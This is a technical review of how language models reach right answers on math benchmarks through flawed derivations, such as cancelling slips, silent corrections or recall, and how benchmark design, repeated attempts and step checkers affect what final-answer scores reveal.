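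In this scheme, a step is "conditionally correct" if it is right apart from any errors carried over from earlier steps. A "procedural error" is a mistake in copying, arithmetic or algebra, and a "conceptual error" is a misunderstanding of the mathematics or the problem. A fourth label marks steps where the model gets stuck. After the slip "7 × 8 = 54", the line "54 + 4 = 58" would be conditionally correct, while "54 + 4 = 60" would be a procedural error. Two procedural errors in a derivation with a right answer could therefore mean that the errors cancelled.

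But Zhang and Graf labelled only sets of problems that a model had answered incorrectly, and they report the total number of each label in a set. Their results therefore don't give a rate of slips in derivations with right answers.

They do show that slips were the most common kind of error, though the models are now old. GPT-4o got only 2 of 30 multiplications right. Errors in these problems often occurred in the final step, when the model added the partial products. If the only slip is in that step, the answer must be wrong, because no later step can cancel or absorb it.

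The labels also missed some errors. In a few sets, models gave wrong answers although the labels showed no clear slip or misunderstanding. OpenAI's o1 did the labelling, and a human expert checked part of it. A checker can at least tell from a wrong answer that there is an error somewhere. When two slips cancel, the answer is right and the checker doesn't have that clue, so a similar process could miss even more of these errors.

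To show that looking for slips is different from looking for shortcuts, Ren and colleagues ran an automatic step checker on 117 solutions that had right answers and in which they had found no shortcut. The checker flagged local slips in 62 of them (53.0%).

The flags don't establish that half of these derivations contained cancelling slips. The researchers don't report having experts confirm the flags, so some may be false alarms. A real slip could also be a misprint, an error in an unused line or an absorbed error. The checker's figures are hard to reconcile. It also flagged 93 of 109 solutions with shortcuts, so 60% of its flags were on these, but the paper reports about 42%. The difference may come from an unexplained weighting.

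### The counts side by side

The table lists what each rate counts and what it is a share of.

| Source | Count | Denominator | Bearing on cancelling slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mang and colleagues, human labels | 15 cases of outcome irrelevance | 131 issues in false positives by one small model | includes them, along with absorbed and ignored slips |
| Mang and colleagues, selected questions | false positives, 14% to 48% | 25 to 29 solutions per model | no separate count, and the selection probably raises the rates |
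| Wang and colleagues | false positives | right answers | undercounts them, because annotators could disregard minor errors |
| Guo and colleagues, soundness | flawed derivations, 50% | 117 right answers | no separate count |
| Guo and colleagues, error types | calculation errors and two other types, about 6% together | all flawed solutions, including those with wrong answers | may miss slips that accompany a larger flaw |
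| Zhang and Graf | steps with each type of error | steps in problem sets with wrong answers | none for right answers |
| Ren and colleagues, by difficulty | shortcuts, 2.2% to 37.4% | all audited solutions | none, because shortcuts need not contain slips |
| Ren and colleagues, by model | shortcuts, 8.2% to 44.1% | right answers | none, for the same reason |
| Ren and colleagues, step checker | flagged slips, 53.0% | 117 right answers without a detected shortcut | could include them, but the paper reports no expert check |

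## Whether the match is chance or the model already had the answer

A model that writes "7 × 8 = 54" and then "54 + 4 = 60" could have arrived at the 60 in three ways.

- It used the 54 and made an independent second slip when it added 4.
- It silently corrected the first slip from earlier text. A language model can draw on everything before the point it has reached, so the 7, the 8 and the 4 in the question were still available, and it may have worked from those instead of from the 54.
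- It had the answer without needing the derivation, because it remembered it or had worked it out internally before it wrote the first line.

In the first case, the text accurately records how the model got its answer, including the mistakes. In the other two, the text leaves out some of the calculation. Those two are hard to tell apart on a problem this short, because reworking 7 × 8 + 4 in one step is much the same as already having the answer. They differ more on a long problem, because a silent correction requires only one earlier value, not the final result.

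Only the first explanation relies on luck, so it is the one whose frequency can be calculated.

### The chance baseline

Dziri and colleagues model a derivation as a chain in which each step applies an operation to the previous result. Let ε be the probability that a step goes wrong when it starts from a right value, and c the probability that a step gives the right value even though it starts from a wrong one. If sₙ is the probability that the value after n steps is right, then

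sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁) = (1 − ε − c)sₙ₋₁ + c.

The first term covers derivations that were right and stayed right, and the second covers those that were wrong and recovered. Starting from s₁ = 1 − ε, this gives

sₙ = c/(c + ε) + (1 − ε − c)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − ε − c/(c + ε)).

The last part shrinks towards zero as n grows, so sₙ tends to c/(c + ε). At that level, as many derivations recover at each step as go wrong. Dziri and colleagues treat c as a ceiling on the recovery rate, so their version of the formula is an upper bound on accuracy.

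They also estimate that c is about ε/m if a step can have m possible outputs and errors are spread evenly over them. A wrong input normally leads to a wrong output, so recovery requires a second error, which has probability ε, and that error must produce the one right value out of m. With ε = 1% and ten possible outputs, c is 0.1%. After 100 steps, 39.2% of derivations then have the right answer, compared with 36.6% if recovery were impossible. The extra 2.6 percentage points are derivations that went wrong and then recovered, and they make up about 7% of the right answers.

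| Steps | Right answers | Right answers without recovery | Share of right answers with a recovered error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82.0% | 81.8% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 39.2% | 36.6% | 7% |
| 300 | 12.4% | 4.9% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 0.004% | over 99.9% |

The last column rises because derivations without any error disappear, while the recovered ones level off at about 9%. A random guess among ten outputs is right 10% of the time, so by 1,000 steps the derivation is no better than a guess.

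Ten possible outputs is a low estimate for arithmetic. With 1,000, only about 1 in 1,400 right answers after 100 steps would contain a recovered error. At the other extreme, a second flip always restores an overall sign, so c equals ε and the recurrence gives the parity formula for signs. The estimate ε/m also assumes that different inputs rarely give the same output, so c can be much larger for a step that takes a remainder or an absolute value.

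### When errors are not independent

The baseline uses the same ε for every problem, but some problems are harder than others. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its problems and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, so the average is still 1%. If c is again a tenth of ε, 59.5% of derivations are right after 100 steps, and 4.8% of those contain a recovered error. Recovered derivations become slightly more common, but flawless ones increase by much more, so the recovered share of right answers falls.

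Dependence between an error and the steps after it can have a far greater effect. If something in the text or the model pulls a derivation back towards the right value, recovery no longer requires a second error that happens to cancel the first. With a recovery chance of c = 10% per step and an error chance of ε = 1%, about 91% of derivations are right after 100 steps, and 60% of those contain a recovered error. Dependence can also lower c, if a model keeps reusing a wrong value once it has written it down.

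So the rate of recovered errors depends mostly on c, and c has to be measured.

### The multiplication experiment of 2023

Dziri and colleagues tested OpenAI models that are now several generations old. They trained GPT-3 to write out long multiplication in a fixed layout, on problems up to three digits by two, and then gave it larger ones. Among the right answers to four-digit by two-digit problems, 82.3% came from derivations with at least one error. (They don't name the model behind this figure, but they describe the problem size as unseen in training, which points to the specially trained GPT-3.)

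They attribute the match to memory, suggesting that multiplication problems "possibly" appear often with their answers in training text, while the intermediate steps do not. A model could then recall the product and write faulty working above it.

There are about 810,000 products of a four-digit and a two-digit number. A model may well have seen 1,200 × 15 many times, but it is much less likely to have seen 4,837 × 62. If the model were recalling answers from memory, right answers with faulty working should occur mostly with round numbers and other common products, which would be easy to check.

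A model can also get some digits of a product right without memory or long multiplication. Dziri and colleagues measured how much of the uncertainty about each digit of the answer is removed by knowing certain digits of the question. The last digits of the two numbers determine the last digit of the product, and knowing their first digits removes about 79% of the uncertainty about its first digit. The researchers found that models learn such patterns, along with the size of the answer and its number of trailing zeros. A model could therefore restore some digits of an answer after a slip in the working, though the middle digits are harder to get this way.

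The same objection applies to another of their tasks, where restoration errors were common and they again suspected memory. A model had to choose numbers from a list to get the highest sum without choosing two neighbours. The output for each number is either "chosen" or "not chosen", so a lucky recovery is easy, and a model can do better than luck by looking at nearby numbers. In a list of ten, knowing the first three numbers removes 97% of the uncertainty about whether to choose the first.

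#### How much of the 82.3% could be chance

In long multiplication, the partial products are separate calculations that the model adds at the end. For 1,234 × 56, they are 7,404 and 61,700, and the answer is 69,104. If a model writes 7,394 and 61,710 instead, the errors cancel. Dziri and colleagues show that if n parts each go wrong with probability ε, and a wrong set of parts still gives the right total with probability at most cₙ, the answer is right with probability at most

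cₙ + (1 − ε)ⁿ(1 − cₙ).

Their bound on cₙ for multiplying a two-digit number by the four digits of the other number is 1%. This doesn't quite rule out chance as the source of the 82.3% share, because that is a share of right answers, and the table above shows how high such a share can get when flawless derivations are rare. If only 0.2% of derivations were flawless and 1% of the others came out right by luck, overall accuracy would be about 1.2%, and about 83% of the right answers would come from derivations with an error.

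To judge whether chance is a realistic explanation, we need to know the accuracy on these problems and the number of right answers. There must have been at least 62 right answers, because no fraction with a smaller denominator rounds to 82.3%. At 1.2% accuracy, getting that many right would take more than 5,000 test problems. Even 10% accuracy would make chance a poor explanation.

#### Right values that count as errors

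Dziri and colleagues report almost no restoration errors in multiplication, which is odd if most right answers followed from faulty working. If later steps use a wrong value, some step between it and the right answer must produce a right value from wrong inputs. That step is either a restoration error or a correct operation on wrong inputs whose errors happen to cancel.

Part of the explanation may be that a derivation needs only one restoration error to reach the right answer. The reported ratio covers all steps in all derivations, so a few such errors in the derivations with right answers would barely change it.

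The data show flawed derivations with right answers and no restoration errors, a pattern that could also come from the rule that any value absent from the reference derivation counts as wrong. If a model wrote 61,700 directly where the reference builds the number digit by digit, that value would count as an error, and the next step would count as a correct operation on a wrong input. A model trained on one fixed layout probably wouldn't depart from it often, but this model had never had to write the layout for a four-digit number. Without a count of how many errors were only values absent from the reference, the 82.3% is equally weak evidence for memory and for cancelling slips.

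### Inserting an error on purpose

A more direct way to measure recovery is to put an error into a sound derivation and let the model continue. In 2024, Yee and colleagues did this with three leading models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, on four sets of school word problems. They used only valid derivations with right answers, changed a number in each, deleted everything after it and had the model write the rest. They had checked that each change would alter the answer if carried through, so a right answer meant that the model had recovered.

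Three annotators then sorted the recoveries into two groups. In the first, the text showed how the model got back to the right value, for example through an apology or a fresh calculation. In the second, the right value appeared with no visible support. The first group also includes cases where the model stated the right value immediately after the wrong one without comment, so it contains some silent corrections.

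With GPT-4, they compared three places for the error. The ranges are across the four sets of problems.

| Changed number | Right answer anyway | Right answer with no visible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the question or an earlier line | 95–99% | 27–37% |
| Newly calculated | 74–79% | 9–27% |
| Newly calculated, then repeated | 26–54% | 7–41% |

These rates are far too high to come from a second, independent error that happens to cancel the first. They also fall as the text gives less support for the right value. The model can reread a copied number in the question, but it has to work out a calculated number again, and repeating the wrong value makes it look more trustworthy. If GPT-4 had already known the final answers, the position of the error should have mattered much less. As a whole, the recoveries fit correction from earlier text better than chance or prior knowledge of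 the answer.

Recoveries without a visible correction are less clear. On ASDiv and SVAMP, two sets of mostly very short problems, they became more common when the error appeared twice. One reason is that GPT-4 openly corrected fewer of those errors, which left more to recover from silently. Among responses without an open correction, the share with right answers stayed between 43% and 48% on these two sets but fell steeply on the other two, for example from 56% to 16% on GSM8K. That would make sense if GPT-4 could get the answer to a very short problem directly from the question rather than from the derivation, but not the answer to a longer one.

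#### Larger errors and random typos

In another experiment, Yee and colleagues raised a number by either 1 or 101. Depending on the model and problem set, the recovery rate was 32–79% for the small errors and 79–100% for the large ones. If the recoveries were due to chance, they would be more common for small errors, because a second error of exactly −1 is much more likely than one of exactly −101. The models seem to have detected implausible values, or at least relied on them less.

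They also replaced ten random characters before the error with typos. This raised Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate from between 62% and 70% to at least 98.5% on every set, and nearly all of these recoveries had no visible correction. Typos carry no information about the right value, so Claude must already have been able to get it in most of the cases where it had used the wrong one. The typos only changed which value it used.

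#### Why these rates don't carry over to a model's own slips

Yee and colleagues used only problems the model had already solved, so it could always produce the right value. An inserted error also differs from one the model makes itself. If a researcher types 54 after "7 × 8 =", the model may have been about to write 56, but if the model writes 54 unprompted, there is a fair chance it didn't have 56 at that point. Recovery from a model's own slips is therefore probably less common than these experiments suggest.

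Yee and colleagues examined 74 faulty derivations in which GPT-4 made the errors itself. In 7, the model carried a calculation error forward, and in 6 it tried to skip steps in a way that resembled the recoveries without visible support. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that both kinds of behaviour occur naturally, but the sample is too small to estimate a recovery rate.

### The same test on reasoning models

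Newer models are often trained to write a long derivation before they answer. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine openly available models of this kind, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They chose mathematics, science and logic problems that all the models had solved, and interrupted each derivation at five points between 10% and 90% of its length. At each point they tried seven changes, including a wrong step, a false mathematical fact and an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then wrote eight continuations, and counted as having recovered if at least five had the right answer.

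Recovery was close to perfect in most cases, and the smallest model did worst. The two strongest models recovered more than 99% of the time even after five wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning in between.

Models often recovered openly, writing "wait" after the inserted text and then explaining what was wrong with it. In undisturbed derivations, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share jumped immediately after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the start of a derivation without changing its content, most of the doubt disappeared, and accuracy fell more consistently than with any other change.

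When a model announces a correction, the new value follows from a fresh calculation in the text, so the correction is not a restoration error. If reasoning models mostly correct themselves this way, restoration errors should be less common in their full derivations than in those of older models. The study can't confirm this because it scored only final answers and did not count silent corrections separately.

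The results show that recovery depends mainly on the model that continues the derivation. When the strongest model, QwQ-32B, took over derivations that the smallest model had begun, it recovered on 97% of the problems. When the smallest model took over from QwQ-32B, it recovered on only 67%, about the same as with its own derivations. Both results are consistent with the continuing model going back to the problem and solving it again.

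### Asking for the answer without a derivation

If a model already has the answer, it should be able to give it without writing any steps. Mang and colleagues tested this on their small Qwen model. They made it output only a final answer and collected its 64 best candidates using beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations at each point. Depending on the benchmark, the right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems.

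When the model had produced a right answer with a flawed derivation, that answer was among the 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws.

These figures are well above chance. A random choice of 64 different whole numbers from 0 to 999 would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The figure is also higher for miracle steps, as expected if the model had used an answer it could reach without the steps.

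But a model with the right answer somewhere in a list of 64 would still need a way to choose it over the other 63, and the flawed derivation might provide one by narrowing down the possibilities. Counting only the model's first choice would better test whether it already had the answer.

Mang and colleagues argue that the problems are too hard and the possible answers too varied for simple guessing. They consider memory a likely contributor, but acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. One of their own examples suggests something other than memory. The answer to this AIME problem is 809, the number of whole numbers up to 2,024 with a certain property. The model's candidates include 1,012, 675, 1,350 and 506, which are approximately a half, a third, two thirds and a quarter of 2,024. They also include 807, 808 and 810, which, like the right answer, are close to two fifths. This looks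 more like a set of plausible proportions, with some uncertainty about the exact count, than like recall of a stored answer. Several candidates are above 999, the highest possible AIME answer, so the candidates weren't limited to answers of the right form.

### A search that found almost nothing

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for restoration errors that models make without interference, but their result was negative. They collected five 2024 models' solutions to about 23,000 problems from three widely used benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked whether each answer was right, whether the derivation contained a mistake that a later step silently corrected, and whether the affected step mattered to the answer.

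Arcuschin and colleagues' check for restoration errors flagged at most 0.12% of any model's right answers on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. It flagged 0.4% to 2.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.2% to 2.1% on mathematics and physics questions from the MMLU exam benchmark. The researchers reported no evidence of restoration errors except in cases of likely contamination, where a model had probably seen the problem and its answer in training.

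This is the largest direct search described here, and it used the broader sense of the term, which includes any silent correction. If errors that cancel were common in right answers, a search this large should have found more of them, unless the checker missed most of them. Arcuschin and colleagues think a better method might still find some cases.

The evidence for contamination is weaker than the evidence for the low rates. The main evidence is that all the problems were public before most of the models' training cutoffs. A model could therefore have remembered an answer, but the dates don't show that any did. The paper also gives two examples of recall, which it calls minimal evidence. In one, Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied a side length that the prompt had left out of a problem from the 1997 Putnam competition. But that model wasn't one of the five, and the problem wasn't from one of the three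 benchmarks.

Their printed examples of flagged solutions don't require memory either. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has to work out how much earlier one film star should leave for a premiere than another. It first writes that she must leave 9 minutes before the other arrives, then replaces this with 21 minutes, the sum of her 16-minute drive and the 5-minute gap she wants. Both of those numbers were already in the derivation or the question, so this is a silent correction from earlier text.

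In another problem, a pear costs $90, a pear and an orange together cost $120, and a banana costs the difference between their prices. DeepSeek V3 subtracts the pear's price from the orange's and gets −60. It then writes that a price can't be negative and continues with 60, the correct price. This is closer to an absorbed error than to a restoration error, because taking the absolute value removes the wrong sign and the model does so explicitly.

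#### Low rates and high recovery

Models recovered from most inserted errors, but silent corrections turned up in few natural derivations. These findings are compatible because the two rates have different denominators. Yee and colleagues report how often models recovered in derivations that all contained an error, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues report how often silent corrections appeared among right answers, most of which probably contain no error. If a model made an important slip in 1% of its derivations and silently recovered from 60% of those, only about 0.6% of its right answers would contain a recovered slip, which is within the range Arcuschin and colleagues found.

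The low rates alone don't rule out chance. The baseline is 0.2% for a 20-step derivation with a 1% error rate and ten possible outputs per step, higher than any of the rates on GSM8K. It falls to about 0.002% with 1,000 possible outputs, far below the rates on MATH. The printed examples are more informative than the rates because they show where the right values could have come from.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

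One test is to keep the text up to the first slip and have the model write the next line many times. After "7 × 8 = 54", a model that uses the 54 should usually write "54 + 4 = 58" and occasionally get various other values. If it writes 60 in a large share of attempts, the second error is unlikely to be an independent slip.

Arcuschin and colleagues used a similar test for illogical shortcuts, a different fault in which a model jumps to a right answer without justification. When they generated new solutions to problems with confirmed shortcuts, 65% again contained one, compared with 18.8% in the original solutions. A fault that recurs this often on the same problem isn't due to chance, though it could have several causes.

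Changing the numbers in the question helps show whether the model remembered the answer. If 7 × 8 + 4 becomes 7 × 9 + 4 and the model still reaches the right answer, now 67, after a slip, it must be working from the question. A remembered answer would stay the same or be missing. New problems also help rule out memory. Arcuschin and colleagues also ran their search for shortcuts on the 2024 Putnam exam and confirmed 14 of 17 flagged cases by hand. The models couldn't have remembered those answers because the exam came out after their training data ended.

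| Test | Independent second slip | Silent correction from earlier text | Answer available without the derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the next line many times after the same slip | right value is rare | right value is common | right value is common |
| Insert a larger error | recovery becomes rarer | recovery stays common or increases | recovery stays common |
| Repeat the wrong value in the text | little change | recovery falls | little change |
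| Change the numbers in the question | little change | recovery continues | recovery stops if the answer was remembered |
| Ask for the answer alone | right answer need not appear | right answer need not appear on long problems | right answer is the first choice |

None of these tests fully separates a silent correction from an answer the model worked out internally before it began to write. In either case, the model can still get the right answer when the numbers change, and it can answer a short problem directly. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to look at the model's internal activity. Arcuschin and colleagues did this for yes-or-no questions. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal values and found that its leaning towards yes or no was partly detectable before it had written any reasoning. In the opening case, a similar classifier could test whether 60 is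 detectable before the first line or only after the model has written the 54.

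## What final answers alone can reveal

A model that correctly works out 7 × 8 + 4 gets 60, and so does a model that writes "7 × 8 = 54" and then "54 + 4 = 60". Any grading rule that uses only the final answer must give both solutions the same mark, because the answers are identical. To tell the solutions apart without reading the steps, a grader needs more output, such as a fuller answer, repeated attempts or answers to other versions of the problem.

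Right answers still say something about a model's derivations as a group. Suppose a share v of them are sound and always end in the right answer, while a flawed derivation ends in the right answer with probability q. The share of right answers with flawed derivations is then

(1 − v)q / (v + (1 − v)q).

If the coincidence rate q is 5% and half of all derivations are sound, about 5% of right answers have flawed derivations. If only 5% of derivations are sound, the share is 49%. The same q therefore matters much more on hard problems, which fits Wang and colleagues' observation that false positives rise with difficulty. Benchmark designers can lower q by changing what they ask for, though they can't control how often a model reasons soundly.

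### Answers that are harder to reach by accident

| Change to the question | Compensating errors | Absorbed errors | Coincidental approximations | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a formula or exact value | a formula catches most accidental ones | catches those that rounding absorbs | catches most | many equivalent forms to grade |
| Allow a larger range of answers | catches few | catches those that the answer format absorbs | catches some | fewer suitable problems |
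| Tighten the tolerance | catches only those that nearly cancel | catches few | catches most | rejects some correct answers |
| Ask for several linked quantities | catches most accidental ones | catches many | catches some | can hint at the method |

Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, describe a physics benchmark that combines several of these changes. One of its published problems asks how closely a prepared quantum state matches the intended one, if each two-qubit operation fails with probability p. The answer is

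1 − (16/75)p² / (1 − (8/5)p + (64/75)p²).

At p = 1% this is 0.99998. If the problem had asked for the value to four decimal places, a model that ignored the errors would have answered 1.0000 and been right. A model asked for the formula must find the correct coefficients.

A formula also has to hold for every p, so errors that happen to cancel at one value usually show up at another. But errors that cancel at every value, such as leaving the ½ out of a triangle's area twice, still give the correct formula.

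Grading formulas takes work because there are many ways to write the same one. Zhu and colleagues start with standard algebra software and add custom routines where it fails. When a formula is too complicated even for that, they ask the model for a short program and run it on inputs that experts chose.

A larger range of possible answers helps only against errors whose results scatter across it. If flawed derivations produced every number from 0 to 999 equally often, 1 in 1,000 would give the right answer. But the two slips in 44 + 70 = 114 cancel exactly, whatever range the problem allows. Asking for the fraction itself, such as 7/22, instead of the sum 7 + 22 often helps more.

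A larger range of possible answers does not stop recall either. When Mang and colleagues asked their model for answers alone, the right answer was among its top 64 guesses about as often on OlympiadBench, where answers can be formulas or sets of numbers, as on AIME.

The choice of quantity matters too. Zhu and colleagues point out that many physics results take values like 0, 1/2 or π regardless of the system's details. They therefore ask for quantities that depend on those details, so that right and wrong reasoning lead to different results.

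A tighter tolerance is most useful for catching rough estimates. If flawed derivations gave values spread evenly within 10% of the right one, a 5% tolerance would accept half of them and a 0.1% tolerance would accept 1 in 100. Errors that cancel exactly would pass at any tolerance. Legitimate rounding also produces small differences, so Zhu and colleagues check exact results to 12 significant digits but let experts set wider limits for numerical results.

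Asking for a second quantity from the same derivation can expose errors that cancel exactly in the first. Suppose two slips δ₁ and δ₂ cancel in an answer with weights f₁ and f₂, so f₁δ₁ + f₂δ₂ = 0. They also cancel in a second quantity with nonzero weights g₁ and g₂ only if g₁/g₂ = f₁/f₂. For example, three notebooks and five pens cost 87 both at the right prices, 14 and 9, and at the wrong prices, 19 and 6. But five notebooks and three pens cost 97 at the right prices and 113 at the wrong ones, so asking for both totals would expose the slips.

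Asking for a second quantity can also reveal an error that doesn't affect the first answer. If a model writes x = −5 instead of x = 5, it still gets |x| right but gets x + 1 wrong. For yes-or-no problems, Zhu and colleagues ask a set of related questions and give credit only if every answer is right. Random guessing gets all five of a set of independent yes-or-no questions right 1 time in 32. Related questions protect less against guessing if one lucky guess determines the answers to several of them.

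Changing the numbers in a problem and asking again also exposes most accidental cancellations.

### What benchmarks that resist guessing have achieved

Zhu and colleagues ran each model five times on 70 research problems. GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and a version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning each got no right answers in 350 attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 1% chance of reaching the right answer by coincidence, the chance of no right answers in all 1,050 would have been about 1 in 38,000. Weak models are therefore very unlikely to guess the benchmark's answers. The zeros are weaker evidence about strong models, whose flawed derivations may come much closer to the right answer. GPT-5 with full reasoning averaged 5.7% without tools, the best such score at the time.

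Achieving this resistance takes a lot of work. A full problem took more than 40 hours of expert work on average, and some went through up to ten rounds of revision.

Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) used a simpler rule for the 100 research-level mathematics questions in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*: a reader who guessed several times without working out any details should have no realistic chance of being right. The 49 contributors sometimes found this hard, and several questions turned out to have only a few possible answers. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra answered 91 of the 100 correctly in a single run. The evaluation compared only final answers, so the score doesn't show how many of the 91 had sound derivations.

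The type of answer may affect how often models take shortcuts. Counting both right and wrong solutions, Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 16% of those on PHYBench, which asks for formulas, and 42% of those on the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, though PHYBench is also among the hardest sets they used. They suggest that whole numbers are easier to search for than formulas, but don't claim to have shown that this is the cause.

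### Repeating the question

A model with a sound method should reach the right answer repeatedly. Errors that cancel by accident should recur less often, because the model would have to make the same combination of errors again.

Suppose a model either has a sound method that gives the right answer in 40% of attempts, or has no sound method and gets the right answer by coincidence in 2%. Before seeing any answers, we consider the two equally likely. A right answer on a single attempt is 20 times as likely if the model has the sound method, so seeing one raises the probability that it does to 95%.

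Now suppose the model makes 20 attempts and only one is right. The 19 wrong answers count heavily against the sound method, and the ratio becomes

(0.40/0.02) × (0.60/0.98)¹⁹ ≈ 0.0018.

The probability that the model has the sound method falls to 0.2%.

| Right answers in 20 attempts | Probability of the sound method |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 98% |

The result depends on how reliable the sound method is. If it works in only 5% of attempts, we would expect about one right answer in 20, and the probability of the sound method rises slightly, from 50% to 58%. One right answer among many wrong ones is therefore weak evidence of a valid derivation, but it doesn't prove a coincidence, because the model may have found a difficult argument once.

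The wrong answers help to estimate how often a flawed derivation reaches the right answer by chance. If 19 wrong answers are scattered among a few dozen plausible values, it isn't surprising that one more attempt lands on the right value. If all 19 are the same number, a lone right answer is harder to explain as an accident.

Some benchmarks require repeated success. Zhu and colleagues call a problem consistently solved if at least four of five runs are right. If coincidence produced the right answer in 2% of runs, it would meet this standard on fewer than one problem in a million. Under this rule, GPT-5's score without tools fell from 5.7% to 4.3%, and every other model's fell to zero. The rule also excludes sound but unreliable work, so the lost points aren't a count of coincidences. For example, a method that succeeds in 40% of attempts passes only 9% of the time. Zhu and colleagues warn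 that five runs are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) applies the same principle to multiple-choice tests. Random guessing among five options would produce the right answer in all ten of ten repetitions about once in ten million.

Repeating a problem doesn't expose a false positive, a right answer from a faulty derivation, when its cause also repeats. If a model's errors cancel every time, as when taking an absolute value removes a sign error, or if the model remembers the answer, the right answer may appear in 18 of 20 attempts, just as it would with a reliable, sound method.

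A majority vote has the same weakness. Self-consistency, a common method, picks the most frequent answer among a model's attempts, on the assumption that sound derivations reach the same answer. Wang and colleagues used a weighted version with one of their models, and false positives persisted as the number of attempts grew.

### One right answer in many attempts

Pass@N counts a problem as solved if at least one of N attempts gives the right answer. Researchers use it to measure what a model can do at its best, but it gives full credit even when only one attempt is right, which is weak evidence by the calculation above.

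If each independent attempt has a probability q of being right by coincidence, the chance of at least one coincidence is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

| Attempts | q = 0.1% | q = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 64 | 6% | 47% |
| 256 | 23% | 92% |
| 1,024 | 64% | over 99.9% |

With a 1% coincidence rate, a model that couldn't solve any of the problems would still score about 92% after 256 attempts at each.

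On their AIME problems, Wang and colleagues compared pass@N with best-of-N, which counts only the solution that the scoring model picks. Pass@N gave many more right answers, but its false positive rate was also much higher. When people checked the derivations, the difference between the two measures was smaller. Pass@N therefore overstates the gain from choosing perfectly among the attempts.

Mang and colleagues found a larger effect in their small model. On AIME 2024, its pass@N kept rising with more attempts, but the score counting only solutions with approved derivations levelled off near 64 attempts and was 26.7% at 1,024. They report a gap of 31.2 percentage points. If that gap is also for 1,024 attempts, ordinary pass@N was about 58%. Rewarding sound steps in training narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

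These figures also show that a uniform 1% coincidence rate is too high for this model. With 1,024 attempts, that rate would have produced at least one right answer to almost every problem, but about 42% of the problems had none. On those problems the rate was probably below 0.3%. Coincidences are evidently concentrated on some problems, so an average rate can't predict pass@N.

The Leipzig benchmark shows how much the measure can change a comparison. Stump and colleagues had three models attempt each question 20 times.

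| Model | Right answers, share of all attempts | Questions right at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 75 of 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 40 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 44 of 100 |

Claude Opus 4.7 gave fewer right answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro but solved more questions at least once. Of the 44 questions it solved, it solved 19 in three or fewer of the 20 attempts. Excluding the 25 it solved more often leaves 75 questions. If each attempt at these had a 1% chance of reaching the right answer by coincidence, about 14 of the questions would get at least one right answer. At 0.1%, one or two would. Coincidence could therefore explain most of the 19 or almost none, depending on the actual rate, which nobody has measured.

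In September, nine newer model configurations attempted each question once, and all nine got the same four wrong. Weaker models, given 20 attempts, had already answered two of those four correctly. Stump and colleagues conclude that one attempt by a stronger model doesn't replace many attempts by weaker ones. Luck is another possible explanation, especially if the right answers were rare.

Some researchers limit their use of pass@N to reduce the problem. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves out pure multiple-choice tests, where 16 random guesses among four options include the right one 99% of the time. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts, so that flawed reasoning has fewer chances to reach the right answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right by coincidence, 32 attempts still include at least one such answer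 28% of the time.

A benchmark that is hard to pass by guessing once may be easier to pass when a model gets many attempts. The audit instructions in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) rate the risk of guessing as minimal if guesses would pass, for example, less than 10% of the time. If each guess has a 9% chance of passing, eight independent guesses are more likely than not to include a right answer.

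### Counting only approved derivations

Verified pass@N counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both a right answer and a derivation that a checker approves. This goes beyond what final answers can show, but it inherits some of the weakness of pass@N. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines a version called CoT-Pass@K. If d of n attempts are right and approved, the estimated chance that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one of them is

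1 − C(n − d, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Ordinary pass@k uses the same formula with the number of right answers in place of d.

Suppose 8 of 64 attempts have the right answer and a checker approves only 2 of the 8. For k = 8, ordinary pass@k is 68% and the verified score is 24%. For k = 64, both are 100%, because one approved solution is enough. Any gap between the two scores at k = 64 therefore comes only from problems where the checker rejected every right answer.

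Scoring over many attempts can make false positives hard to see, as Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) found in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* For older Qwen models, scores after 64 attempts were on average 19.7 points lower when right answers counted only if their reasoning was verified. For newer, fairly small models, the gap was only 4.1 points. The newer models typically reached the right answer dozens of times on each problem they solved, so rejecting a few of those attempts rarely affected the score.

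The small gap may partly reflect errors the checkers missed, so it doesn't establish that newer models' derivations are nearly always sound. When Taşaltı and colleagues changed one number in the middle of solutions with right answers, the checkers approved about as many as before, for example 93% with DeepSeek V4-Flash and 98% with Qwen3.6. A wrong number followed by correct values looks much like a slip and a restoration error, so these checkers would probably miss many cancelling slips too. However, Taşaltı and colleagues didn't confirm that later steps used each altered number, so some of the changes may have been harmless.

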